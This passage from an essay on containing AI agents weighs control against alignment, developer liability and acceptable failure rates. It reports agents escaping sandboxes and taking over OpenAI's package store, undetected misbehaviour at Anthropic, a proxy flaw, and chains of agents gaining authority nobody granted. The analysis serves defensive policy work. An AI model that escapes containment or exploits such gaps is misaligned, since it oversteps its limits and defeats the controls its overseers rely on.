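By September 2026, defenders of the normal-technology view had moderated their position. They conceded that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast agents could improve at hacking. They still agreed with security engineers that known precautions would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But they no longer thought old security methods would be enough for more capable agents, and they wanted much more investment in control, meaning restrictions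 outside the model.

They wanted to spend the money on research, on turning existing research into tools that companies can use, and on making sure staff use them. They also expected an additional dollar to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment, partly because AI companies had neglected control. This seems plausible for 2026. For instance, one of OpenAI's proxies accepted any address that ended in the name of Microsoft's storage service without checking that the address was real, a flaw that can be fixed without a scientific breakthrough.

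It is less clear that known precautions would have been enough. OpenAI took some after the first takeover of its package store, and agents escaped again within about a day. The right precaution is easy to name after an incident. By Herley's reasoning, the claim that known precautions would have been enough at least has the advantage of being falsifiable, because an escape from a well-run system that followed all the usual advice would refute it.

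Supporters of the middle view are also reassured that agents began to misbehave in public while they were still doing limited damage and were bad at hiding it, which gives companies and governments time to react. This argument has some merit, but we hear only about the misbehavior that somebody detected. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months even though its models weren't trying to conceal them.

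The middle view offers a way to choose an acceptable failure rate but doesn't specify one. If developers are liable for what their agents do, outsiders' losses become the developer's losses, and the company in the earlier example would buy the $30,000 control. This works only up to what the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million and it has reason to spend only about that much on avoiding the damage. For very large harms, supporters therefore need their other proposal, standards for how companies are run, such as who has the authority to stop a test, because standards can require precautions that a company wouldn't choose to pay for.

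Neither liability nor control helps against someone who deliberately uses an agent to attack others. The attacker won't sandbox the agent, so the failure rate of sandboxes doesn't matter in this case, and potential victims need stronger defences of their own.

### What the disagreements are about

Willison and Anthropic disagree less than they appear to. Willison applies his failing grade to a single control, while Anthropic is describing whole systems when it replies that risk never disappears, so both statements can be true. Anthropic also writes that protection inside the model isn't enough on its own, and Willison praised its account of its sandboxes. They disagree about what to do when there is no sandbox. Anthropic designed auto mode to make up for missing limits in the environment, whereas Willison thinks an agent that might attract an attacker shouldn't run without those limits.

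Confusing a control with the whole system can also make a product seem safer than it is. CoSAI separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there, and a sandbox that never fails addresses only the first. CoSAI also recommends that an agent handing work to another should never pass on more authority than it has. Otherwise, a chain of agents could gain powers that nobody meant to give any of them, even if every sandbox worked perfectly.

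Several of the other disputes are factual. One is whether containment will fail almost every time against more capable agents, as the alignment researchers predict. Others are whether developers can remove flaws faster than agents learn to find them, and whether money spent on control prevents more harm than money spent on alignment. People who disagree about these questions will choose different failure rates even if they want the same outcome.

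The acceptable failure rate depends partly on values, so better measurements wouldn't settle the argument. Two directors could agree on every figure for the payment agent and still disagree about whether to accept the one-in-1,000 chance of a ruinous loss. One might accept it because the company can afford the average loss, while the other might refuse to risk the company at those odds. They might also disagree about how much a customer's loss should count against the company's savings.

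The disagreement is sharper between a company and everyone else. At one failure per 500,000 runs, the payment agent's owner has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong payment each year and may consider that acceptable. If 1,000 companies make the same choice, their customers and suppliers, who had no part in the decision, face about 200 wrong payments a year, worth $10 million in total.
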